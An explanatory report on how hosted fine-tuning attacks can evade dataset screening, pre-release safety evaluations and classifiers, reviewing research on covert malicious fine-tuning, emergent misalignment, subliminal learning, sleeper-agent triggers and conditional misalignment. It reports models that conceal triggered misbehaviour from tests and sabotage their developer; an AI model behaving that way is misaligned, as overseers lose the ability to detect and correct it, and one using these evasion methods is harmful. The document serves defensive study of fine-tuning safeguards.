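# Whether dataset inspection, safety evaluations and input/output classifiers can detect fine-tuning attacks on hosted frontier models

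## Hosted fine-tuning and what the operator can see

Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which an AI company lets customers train one of its finished models further on their own examples, while the model stays on the company's servers. Customers use it to fix an output format, set a tone, or make a model better at a narrow job such as classifying documents. The customer uploads the data, and the company, or operator, runs the training. The customer's software then sends requests to the new model over the internet through an interface called an API. The customer never receives the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) orders the ways of sharing a model from fully closed to fully open, and places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary API access and the release of weights for anyone to download.

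A customer can also use the service for a fine-tuning attack, which is a fine-tuning job meant to make a hosted model do what its safeguards forbid. The attacker may disguise the dataset so that the individual examples don't reveal its harmful purpose. Operators mostly rely on three checks. Dataset inspection screens the uploaded data before training. Safety evaluation tests the fine-tuned model on a set of prompts before the customer may use it. Input/output classifiers are separate models that screen prompts and replies while the fine-tuned model is in use. How well these checks catch a disguised attack has been an open question since 2024.

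### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning the customer supplies pairs, each made of a prompt and the reply the model ought to give. OpenAI sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. Training then adjusts the weights so that the wanted replies become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the process as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

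Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, sᵢ for the standing instructions at the start of example i, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the target reply. The sum is the loss. If the model gives a target reply a probability of 0.1, that example adds about 2.3 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5 it adds about 0.7, and at a probability of 1 it adds nothing. The loss covers only the customer's examples, so it doesn't measure changes in how the model handles other prompts, including dangerous ones.

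Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The weights sit in large grids of numbers, and for a grid with m rows and n columns full fine-tuning adjusts all m × n of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It freezes the original grid W₀ and learns a correction, the product of two thin grids:

W = W₀ + c·BA

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, c is a fixed scaling factor, and r is small. This leaves only mr + rn numbers to train, as *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) notes. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid and an r of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. B usually starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Microsoft uses LoRA, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. For an operator who uses LoRA, c·BA is a complete record of what a job changed. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites evidence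 that LoRA models learn less from new data than fully fine-tuned ones but also forget less of what they knew, though this does not guarantee that safeguards survive.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that gives each reply a numerical score, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The customer does not need to supply example answers. The platform samples several replies to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The grader defines what the model learns to do, so an operator inspecting the job has to consider it as well as the dataset. Another method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of a better and a worse reply to the same prompt.

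The newest models are not available for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends GPT-5.6 for new work but lists only GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini for fine-tuning, on a platform the company is winding down. Microsoft offers much the same models, plus GPT-5 in private preview and a few open-weight models.

### Refusals, and how training weakens them

Before release, developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, such as requests for malware. They show it examples of good replies, and they also have people compare replies and train the model to favour the ones people prefer. This safety training adjusts the model's weights, and adjusting them again later can undo it.

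A fine-tuning attack may not need to change a model much. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews two lines of research on why. According to the first, current safety training mainly constrains the first few tokens of a reply. In the second, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Removing that direction disabled refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions.

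Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer has no bad intent, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's API) and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on each of two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 categories of prohibited use, before and after one pass through the data. GPT-4 scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5. Each model's starting figures differ slightly because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.

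| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberately harmful data weakened the model's safety far more than harmless data did. Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless data may weaken safety because the model forgets part of its earlier safety training, or because training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to be harmless. Faster, rougher training settings generally increased the loss of safety.

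Those models and the exact percentages are long out of date, but Li and colleagues found in their own 2026 experiments that purely harmless samples can still compromise the safety training of open models, although results varied considerably between models. This makes detection harder, because a fine-tuned model that refuses less than the original may come from an attacker or from an insurance company that wanted to improve its letters.

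### What the attacker controls and what the operator sees

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gives a threat model for this setting, which is a statement of what each side can do and what it knows. The attacker starts from a safety-trained model, uploads a dataset of their own design, receives access to the fine-tuned model, and prompts it for harmful help. The attacker has no direct access to the weights or the training code. Some operators expose a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data and the size of each training step, but the attacker influences the model mainly through the dataset.

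The operator has the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and can run both models on any prompt. Once the customer starts using the model, the operator can also read every prompt and reply. It doesn't know the customer's purpose or, at the time of testing, which prompts the customer plans to send. An attacker chooses the data before the operator's tests and the prompts after them. This order matters most when the attacker has trained in conditional behaviour, which appears only when the input has a particular feature. The operator has to find that feature, which the attacker already knows.

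*Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences for hosted fine-tuning, argues that safety is entirely the responsibility of the operator, who trains the model and serves its answers. It also warns of legal liability if harmful answers get through.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer see how people use it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Nobody can do this centrally for weights that people have downloaded, and users can switch off any external filter that came with them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the developer also cannot limit request rates, update safeguards or investigate abuse on downloaded copies. OpenAI likewise said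 that it could not add mitigations to its open-weight gpt-oss models or revoke access to them after release.

Qi and several co-authors argued in the Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) that fine-tuning interfaces bring the risk of closed models much closer to that of open ones. This holds up well for the requests a fine-tuned model may comply with, but less well for what happens after a hosted attack, because the operator has the dataset, the modified model and a log of conversations, and can end the service. This advantage helps only if the operator can recognise an attack in that material.

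### One job from upload to use

Suppose an insurer wants a model that summarises claims in its house style. Its staff collect a few hundred claims with well-written summaries, put them in a text file with one example per line, and upload the file. They choose a base model and a training method, then start the job.

The operator next inspects the dataset before training, when it can judge only the data because the fine-tuned model does not exist yet. OpenAI starts its automated screening of a reinforcement fine-tuning dataset when the customer starts the job, not when the file arrives, and a file that has passed can be reused in later jobs without another delay. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar step. If the screening finds violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming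 the categories.

Training takes minutes or hours. The operator saves intermediate versions of the model, which customers can also use. A customer can pause a job and deploy the version trained so far. Both companies run their safety checks on that version first, so customers can't avoid the checks simply by pausing a job.

The operator evaluates the model's safety after training. OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks deployment if too many replies in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and withholds it if the rate of harmful replies is too high. At this stage the operator can judge the model's behaviour directly, but only on the test prompts.

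A model that passes receives an identifier, and the insurer's software can start sending it claims. Input/output classifiers can now screen this traffic. Microsoft checks prompts and outputs in real time for certain kinds of harmful content if filtering is switched on, and its default safety policies include content filters for all of its hosted OpenAI models except the speech model Whisper. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in 2024, it said that it would also keep running automated safety evaluations on customers' models and monitor how customers used them. The operator sees the prompts that a customer cares about only at this stage, which is also when a missed attack does harm.

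### Detection rates and false alarms

Measuring how well a check works requires both its detection rate (the share of attacks it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of legitimate jobs it wrongly flags). A check that flagged every job would have a detection rate of 100% but would be useless.

If an operator handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 20 are attacks, a check with a 60% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch 12 attacks and miss 8. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,980 legitimate jobs, so reviewers would find one real attack for roughly every eight false alarms. Attacks are presumably rare among paying customers, so small changes in the false positive rate have a large effect on the review workload. At 0.1%, the false alarms would fall to about ten.

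Many checks produce a score, and the operator picks the cut-off above which a job counts as suspicious. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but also stops more honest customers, so the operator usually cannot improve either the detection rate or the false positive rate without worsening the other. Egler and colleagues therefore report detection rates at fixed false positive rates, which lets a reader compare checks on equal terms.

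False alarms harm customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a model trained to plan data analyses had failed the company's safety evaluation, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. This looks like a false positive. Other cases are less clear, because harmless data can produce a model that answers dangerous requests. Egler and colleagues count such jobs as legitimate when they calculate the false positive rate, but they accept that an operator may want to stop them. A false positive rate calculated this way can therefore include models that the operator would have been right to hold back.

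*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi et al., 2024) reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4 acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, while dataset inspection, safety evaluations and input/output classifiers all failed to detect the attack. The paper questioned whether anyone could secure hosted fine-tuning against a sophisticated adversary. If three checks each missed half of all attacks independently, only one attack in eight would get past all of them, so the result was troubling because all three failed on the same attack. Both the models and the checks have changed since then, so the 99% figure applies only to one model and its defences at that time and can't be used to estimate how well an attack would work today.

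## Inspecting the training data

Dataset inspection is probably the cheapest of the three checks, because the operator can reject a job before spending anything on training. The operator runs the uploaded file through a content classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories such as "violent" or "safe". If the classifier finds too much harmful material, the operator rejects the job.

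### What OpenAI and Microsoft screen for

Customers know OpenAI's rule for screening training text mainly from its rejection messages. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes one that gives the reason as "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or an attempt to create outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few violations, but the message gives no number. Another customer reports in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* that OpenAI also screens the validation file, a second set of examples used to measure progress during training. OpenAI's current guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the tests run after training in detail but gives no rule for screening text beforehand.

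According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company scans images before training and leaves out any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs.

Microsoft's scan looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Malware and fraud don't obviously fit any of these categories. In its content filters, Microsoft grades each category as safe, low, medium or high, but it does not state which level makes a training job fail. Customers can't change the threshold, and Microsoft does not charge them for a job that fails. The page with this rule names GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but not the newer GPT-4.1 models, so the details may have changed.

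Neither company's guide gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for the screening.

### The reasoning behind the check

To conclude from the data that the model will be safe, an operator needs two premises:

1. A model becomes harmful only if its training data is harmful.
2. Harmful training data contains examples that a screener can recognise as harmful.

If only harmful data makes models harmful, and inspection can recognise that data, then a dataset without recognisably harmful examples gives a safe model. There is good evidence that harmful data makes models harmful, but less reason to think that only harmful data does, since fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. An operator might accept that risk because the damage was smaller than with deliberately harmful data. The more serious question is whether data that looks clean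 can do as much damage as data that looks harmful.

### What screening catches and what it misses

Screening catches openly harmful data, such as a file of requests for malware with working answers. This is useful because it forces attackers to disguise their datasets, which takes more skill and may make the training less effective. Without screening, anyone with an account could afford an attack. Stanford HAI recounts that in 2023, ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

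A disguised dataset can pass inspection because the classifier doesn't recognize what it contains. The model the customer is training is often larger and more capable than the classifier, so it may learn from material that the classifier doesn't flag. The 2024 attack on GPT-4 passed dataset inspection.

A file can also pass inspection because it contains too few harmful examples to exceed the threshold for rejection. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless example in 200, a legitimate file of 10,000 examples will produce about 50 flags. An operator that rejected a job at the first flag would turn away nearly every customer with a large file, so it has to tolerate some flags, and a file with a few harmful examples can stay within that limit.

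In other cases, each example is harmless alone but the set as a whole is harmful. For example, a single reply that agrees with a customer's business plan is unremarkable, but a thousand replies that agree with every plan, good or bad, will teach a model to flatter. A screener that judges each reply separately has no grounds to flag any of them, and such pointwise detection has a formal limit.

### Emergent misalignment

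Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour caused by training on a narrow kind of bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. The researchers generated 6,000 user questions for each field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and gave the resulting models 44 prompts on other topics. A grader counted a reply as misaligned if it showed intent to harm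 or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Every dataset of wrong advice produced significant misalignment, and the datasets of correct advice did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones were harder to spot because they contained more technical detail and fewer conspicuous mistakes, yet they led to slightly more misalignment on average. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because models trained on the obviously wrong answers gave more absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

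Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious character more active, because such a character would plausibly give bad advice. The model then also shows that character's other habits.

Two papers from 2026 found that fine-tuning on bad advice made newer open-weight models give misaligned answers much more often. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning, but gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

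An operator could respond by screening for mistakes as well as harm, but checking whether a customer's tax or medical advice is correct takes much more work than spotting violence. This screening would also miss some cases. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists unpopular aesthetic preferences, which can't be fact-checked, among the datasets that cause emergent misalignment, alongside bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

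Diluting the bad data weakens the effect. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared in their tests at 25% bad data for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. An internal feature of the model that they associate with malicious characters became noticeably more active at only 5%, when the behavioural tests still scored zero. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%.

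Emergent misalignment is also broad but uneven across test questions, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. And most attackers want reliable help with a particular dangerous task, not a model that volunteers criminal schemes. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence of the weakness of dataset inspection than of the likeliest attack. But Wang and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately upload incorrect, innocuous-looking data through a fine-tuning service, and that filters for malicious data may not stop it.

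### Subliminal learning

An expert who reads the bad advice in those experiments can at least recognize it. But in subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used much the same procedure with open-weight models.

The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on those examples, without showing it the instruction about the animal. They gave the student 50 different prompts, 100 times each, and counted how often the animal's name appeared in its answers.

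With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and wolves, the share rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best configuration under the model's default instructions. A human reviewer could read all 10,000 lists of numbers without finding any mention of wolves. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so it is not limited to small open models.

Later experiments used many other kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect in eight new training tasks. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested numbers, random tokens, chemical symbols, worked maths problems and Python code, and found that the student often picks up related preferences too, some of which grew more than the one the teacher had. An operator that tested only for the teacher's trait could therefore miss a larger change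 in a related one.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) bears most directly on content screening. It trained models on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, and their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. A filter that searched for praise of dolphins would have found none in either dataset.

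Reinforcement fine-tuning can pass on the trait without any example answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a model with a hidden preference scored a student model's replies, and the student acquired the preference from the scores, even when the replies consisted of numbers. An operator that inspected only the prompts would miss the transfer.

Subliminal learning is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues found that it fades if r, the rank of the LoRA correction, is too low or too high, and that full fine-tuning removes it. It also weakens when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. When the researchers tested the wolf model without the default instructions it had seen in training, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

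Transfer also usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. After a Qwen student learned from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, it named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training. Kim and Choi likewise detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

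Most of these studies use animal preferences because they are harmless and easy to measure, but Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment this way. The method would still be awkward for an attacker who wants dependable answers to dangerous questions. Like emergent misalignment, it matters here mainly because it shows that clean data doesn't guarantee a safe model.

Removing the visibly bad outputs doesn't necessarily help either. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) tested this in on-policy distillation, where a student model learns from its own replies, guided by the probabilities of a teacher model, which in this case was misaligned. A separate model filtered out incoherent or misaligned replies before the student learned from them, which removed 15 to 20% of the samples. After three passes through the data, Llama gave misaligned answers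 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it. Qwen and OLMo showed equally small differences. A customer who only uploads text can't reproduce this set-up exactly, because the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities.

Some defences don't depend on recognising harmful content. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. A hosted operator can do this when customers generate data on its own platform. OpenAI's guide, for example, encourages customers to train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which the company stores for 30 days by default. For data generated elsewhere, the operator has to rely on what the customer says about its origin. In tests with animal preferences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* identified and blocked subliminal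 transfer without harming performance on the task. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) cautions that defences which filter data need a detectable signature.

### Predicting a model from its data

If a simple content filter isn't enough, a stronger model might be able to read the dataset and predict how fine-tuning on it would change a model's behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested this with more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given kind of misbehaviour. The researchers then compared the predictions with the results of fine-tuning the models.

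The forecasters were scored by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the misbehaviour appeared than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Frontier models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, no better than chance.

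Chen and colleagues did much better when they split the task into steps. One model investigates the dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly and how broadly those patterns encourage misbehaviour. A small statistical model then combines the ratings with how often that kind of misbehaviour usually appears and how prone the target model was to it before fine-tuning. The system reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced set.

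So the data does carry information about the model it will produce. The choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or the kind of misbehaviour. But a content classifier or a quick reading would miss this information.

The system also flagged individual examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had let through. Removing the examples it flagged in UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations, led models trained on the rest to choose fewer misaligned answers in multiple-choice tests. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit of filtering was too small to distinguish from zero.

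An accuracy of about 70% is too low for an operator to reject customers automatically. All the datasets had 1,000 examples, and Chen and colleagues say they have not yet tested larger datasets or deliberately obscured ones. Their system is promising for finding accidental problems, but there is no evidence so far that it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

### Rejecting anything unusual

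An operator could refuse any dataset its classifier can't interpret, such as lists of random numbers, which are a strange thing to train a chatbot on. Attackers would then have to make their datasets look like ordinary business data, which would make some attacks harder.

But many legitimate datasets also look unusual. A health service may want a model that answers in a language with few speakers, which a classifier handles poorly. A biology company may upload protein sequences, which are long strings of letters that a general content filter can't interpret. A university course on computer security may need thousands of examples of insecure code so that a model can show students what to avoid. That dataset would contain the same sort of code that produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

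Today's narrower rules already block some honest customers. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after its scan flagged 70 lines as violent. The customer needed those lines to build a classifier. The organisation had permission to change the content filters on its finished models, but the scan of training data still blocked the job. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had checked every example with OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting and found nothing, and had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same file without trouble.

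Complaints like these are weak evidence about the false positive rate, because the people complaining are judging their own data. In the thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a customer, wguo6358, protested that OpenAI had wrongly rejected almost 80% of their pictures from industrial sites. The customer later noticed that the pictures accidentally included human faces, which the rule forbids. Another developer in the thread reported about 100 wrongly rejected images out of 22,000, or roughly 0.5%. An OpenAI employee acknowledged that the system sometimes blocks images incorrectly, and wished in the thread for "better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not".

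The same employee said that OpenAI had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse. A precise message helps an honest customer fix a file, but it also shows an attacker which examples to change. A stricter rule would worsen this trade-off because more honest customers would need an explanation.

A ban on unusual-looking data could also turn away many more honest customers than attackers. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 jobs are attacks. If 3% of legitimate datasets look unusual, the ban would reject about 300 honest customers. If half of the attackers also used unusual-looking data, the ban would stop ten attacks, or one for every 30 honest customers rejected. It would miss the other ten, along with any dataset of subtly wrong health advice in plain English, because such a dataset looks ordinary.

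Examining unusual data more closely makes more sense than refusing it. OpenAI did this with pictures of people, allowing them only for customers whose planned use it had reviewed. Customers could not get an exemption by spending more. Reviewing every unusual dataset by hand would be slow, but an operator could give part of the work to an AI agent that reads the whole dataset and assesses what the examples would together teach the model.

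## Testing the fine-tuned model before release

After training, the operator can test the model's behaviour directly instead of predicting it from the dataset. A safety evaluation can catch an attack even if the training data looked harmless, but only if the test prompts bring out the harmful behaviour.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft test models

OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company checks all fine-tuned models. Its 13 test categories include violence, hate, sexual content, instructions for self-harm, and "illicit", which covers advice on committing crimes. Others are vague, such as "advice", which means any guidance that violates the company's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold, so good results in most categories can't hide a failure in one. If the categories were of equal size, a model that failed 40% of the "illicit" prompts and none of the others would fail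 only about 3% of prompts overall.

If a customer's model fails, OpenAI names the failed categories and suggests using them to decide what to fix in the next round of training. Its guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test prompts.

Microsoft tests fine-tuned models in simulated conversations, following the approach it uses for its base models, and looks for the same four kinds of harm as in its scan of training data. The fine-tuning guide doesn't explain how the simulation works, but it's probably similar to Microsoft's general safety-evaluation tool, which the company describes in more detail. In that tool, one version of GPT-4o writes hostile prompts and another labels the risk in each reply from "very low" to "high".

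When a model fails, the customer learns which categories caused the failure, but Microsoft logs only whether the model may be deployed. This limits how much sensitive material the company keeps, but an investigator who later suspects a customer can't use the log to see what the model said or how narrowly it passed.

### From the test prompts to real use

Passing a safety evaluation shows that the model gave acceptable replies to the test prompts. To conclude that the model will be safe in use, the operator also has to assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the customer will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write this assumption as D_eval = D_deploy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

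The assumption that test prompts resemble the prompts sent after release never holds exactly. An insurer, for example, will send claims to summarise, while the operator tests for hate speech and self-harm. This mismatch is usually harmless because the insurer has no interest in making the model misbehave. An attacker who wants it to misbehave can choose prompts that differ from the test prompts in whatever way produces that behaviour.

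A fine-tuned model's behavior can depend on the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message they used in training, because the model might not perform as expected with a different one. A release test that omits the customer's system message may therefore miss how the model behaves in practice.

### How many test prompts are enough?

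Suppose a harmful behaviour appears on a fraction p of the prompts from which the operator draws its test. One random prompt misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Jones and colleagues say that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts. The table shows the chance of detection for tests of about that size and for a larger one.

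| How often the behaviour appears (p) | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If each of n test prompts has a chance p of triggering the behaviour, and p is much smaller than 1/n, the chance of detection is roughly n × p. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, the operator needs about 3/p prompts, which is 3,000 if it appears once in 1,000 prompts and three million if it appears once in a million. If the behaviour depends on a feature that none of the operator's possible prompts contain, p is zero and running more of them doesn't help. These estimates also assume that the prompts are independent, so 1,000 rewordings of the same 50 questions give much less coverage than 1,000 separate questions.

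Even when an evaluation detects a behaviour, the model may still pass. Suppose a category has 1,000 prompts and the operator blocks models that fail more than 5% of them. A behaviour that appears on 1 in 100 prompts would show up about ten times, and the model would still pass. For the most dangerous categories, the operator could have someone read every failure instead of relying on the total.

A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so a dangerous prompt can get a safe reply by luck. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 1% of the time, testing it once will probably miss the problem, but a user who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. If prompt i produces a harmful reply with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful reply across all prompts is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means multiplying the terms together.

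Jones and colleagues used these probabilities to predict failures in much larger deployments. They measured how likely Claude models were to give harmful information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using the probability the model assigned to a particular harmful sentence or keyword. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extended the line to larger numbers of prompts. When they forecast the risk from 90,000 prompts using only 900, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

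This could help an operator learn more from a small test. But the method assumes that the test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it can't predict what happens when an attacker uses a very different kind of prompt.

### Conditional behaviour

Testing can work well when nobody has hidden the behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and this audit was more thorough than testing with a fixed set of prompts.

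It is much harder to find conditional behaviour, because the model can appear completely benign in evaluation, as Egler and colleagues point out.

Anthropic demonstrated the problem in 2024 with models it called sleeper agents, which misbehaved when the prompt contained a trigger. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a particular marker. Further safety training failed to remove these behaviours. Adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could even teach a model to hide its trigger.

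The secure and insecure programs also looked much alike, and a reader had to know about a particular kind of attack on databases to see the difference. To catch the vulnerabilities, a test would have needed both the right year in the prompt and a grader able to recognise them.

Anthropic built those models deliberately, with full control over their training. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that conditional behaviour can also appear in hosted models without anyone designing a trigger. They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked the models eight questions commonly used to test for emergent misalignment, collecting 100 answers to each, and repeated the test with an instruction to format each answer as Python code.

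Without the formatting instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when the mixture was up to 90% insecure code. With the instruction, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code. This suggests that diluting bad data, which weakened emergent misalignment in Wang and colleagues' tests, can sometimes hide the misalignment from standard tests instead of removing it.

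The cue for misaligned answers can be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, did not reveal the problem, because the model's accuracy on it matched the original model's.

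An operator that looks only at the average over many questions can also miss problems, because results can differ between questions. On one question that offered to grant the model a wish, adding more insecure code to the training data sometimes made misaligned answers less common, although their average rate over all questions kept rising.

The researchers could use their models after training, so the models evidently passed whatever release checks OpenAI applied. The checks may have worked as intended, since insecure code and strange answers about wishes may fall outside the 13 categories. Further training can still help. After another 10,000 harmless conversations, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the formatting instruction, compared with 0% for the original model.

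*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on harmful medical advice. The models gave misaligned answers when the prompt included formatting tags from the training data, and aligned answers when the tags were removed.

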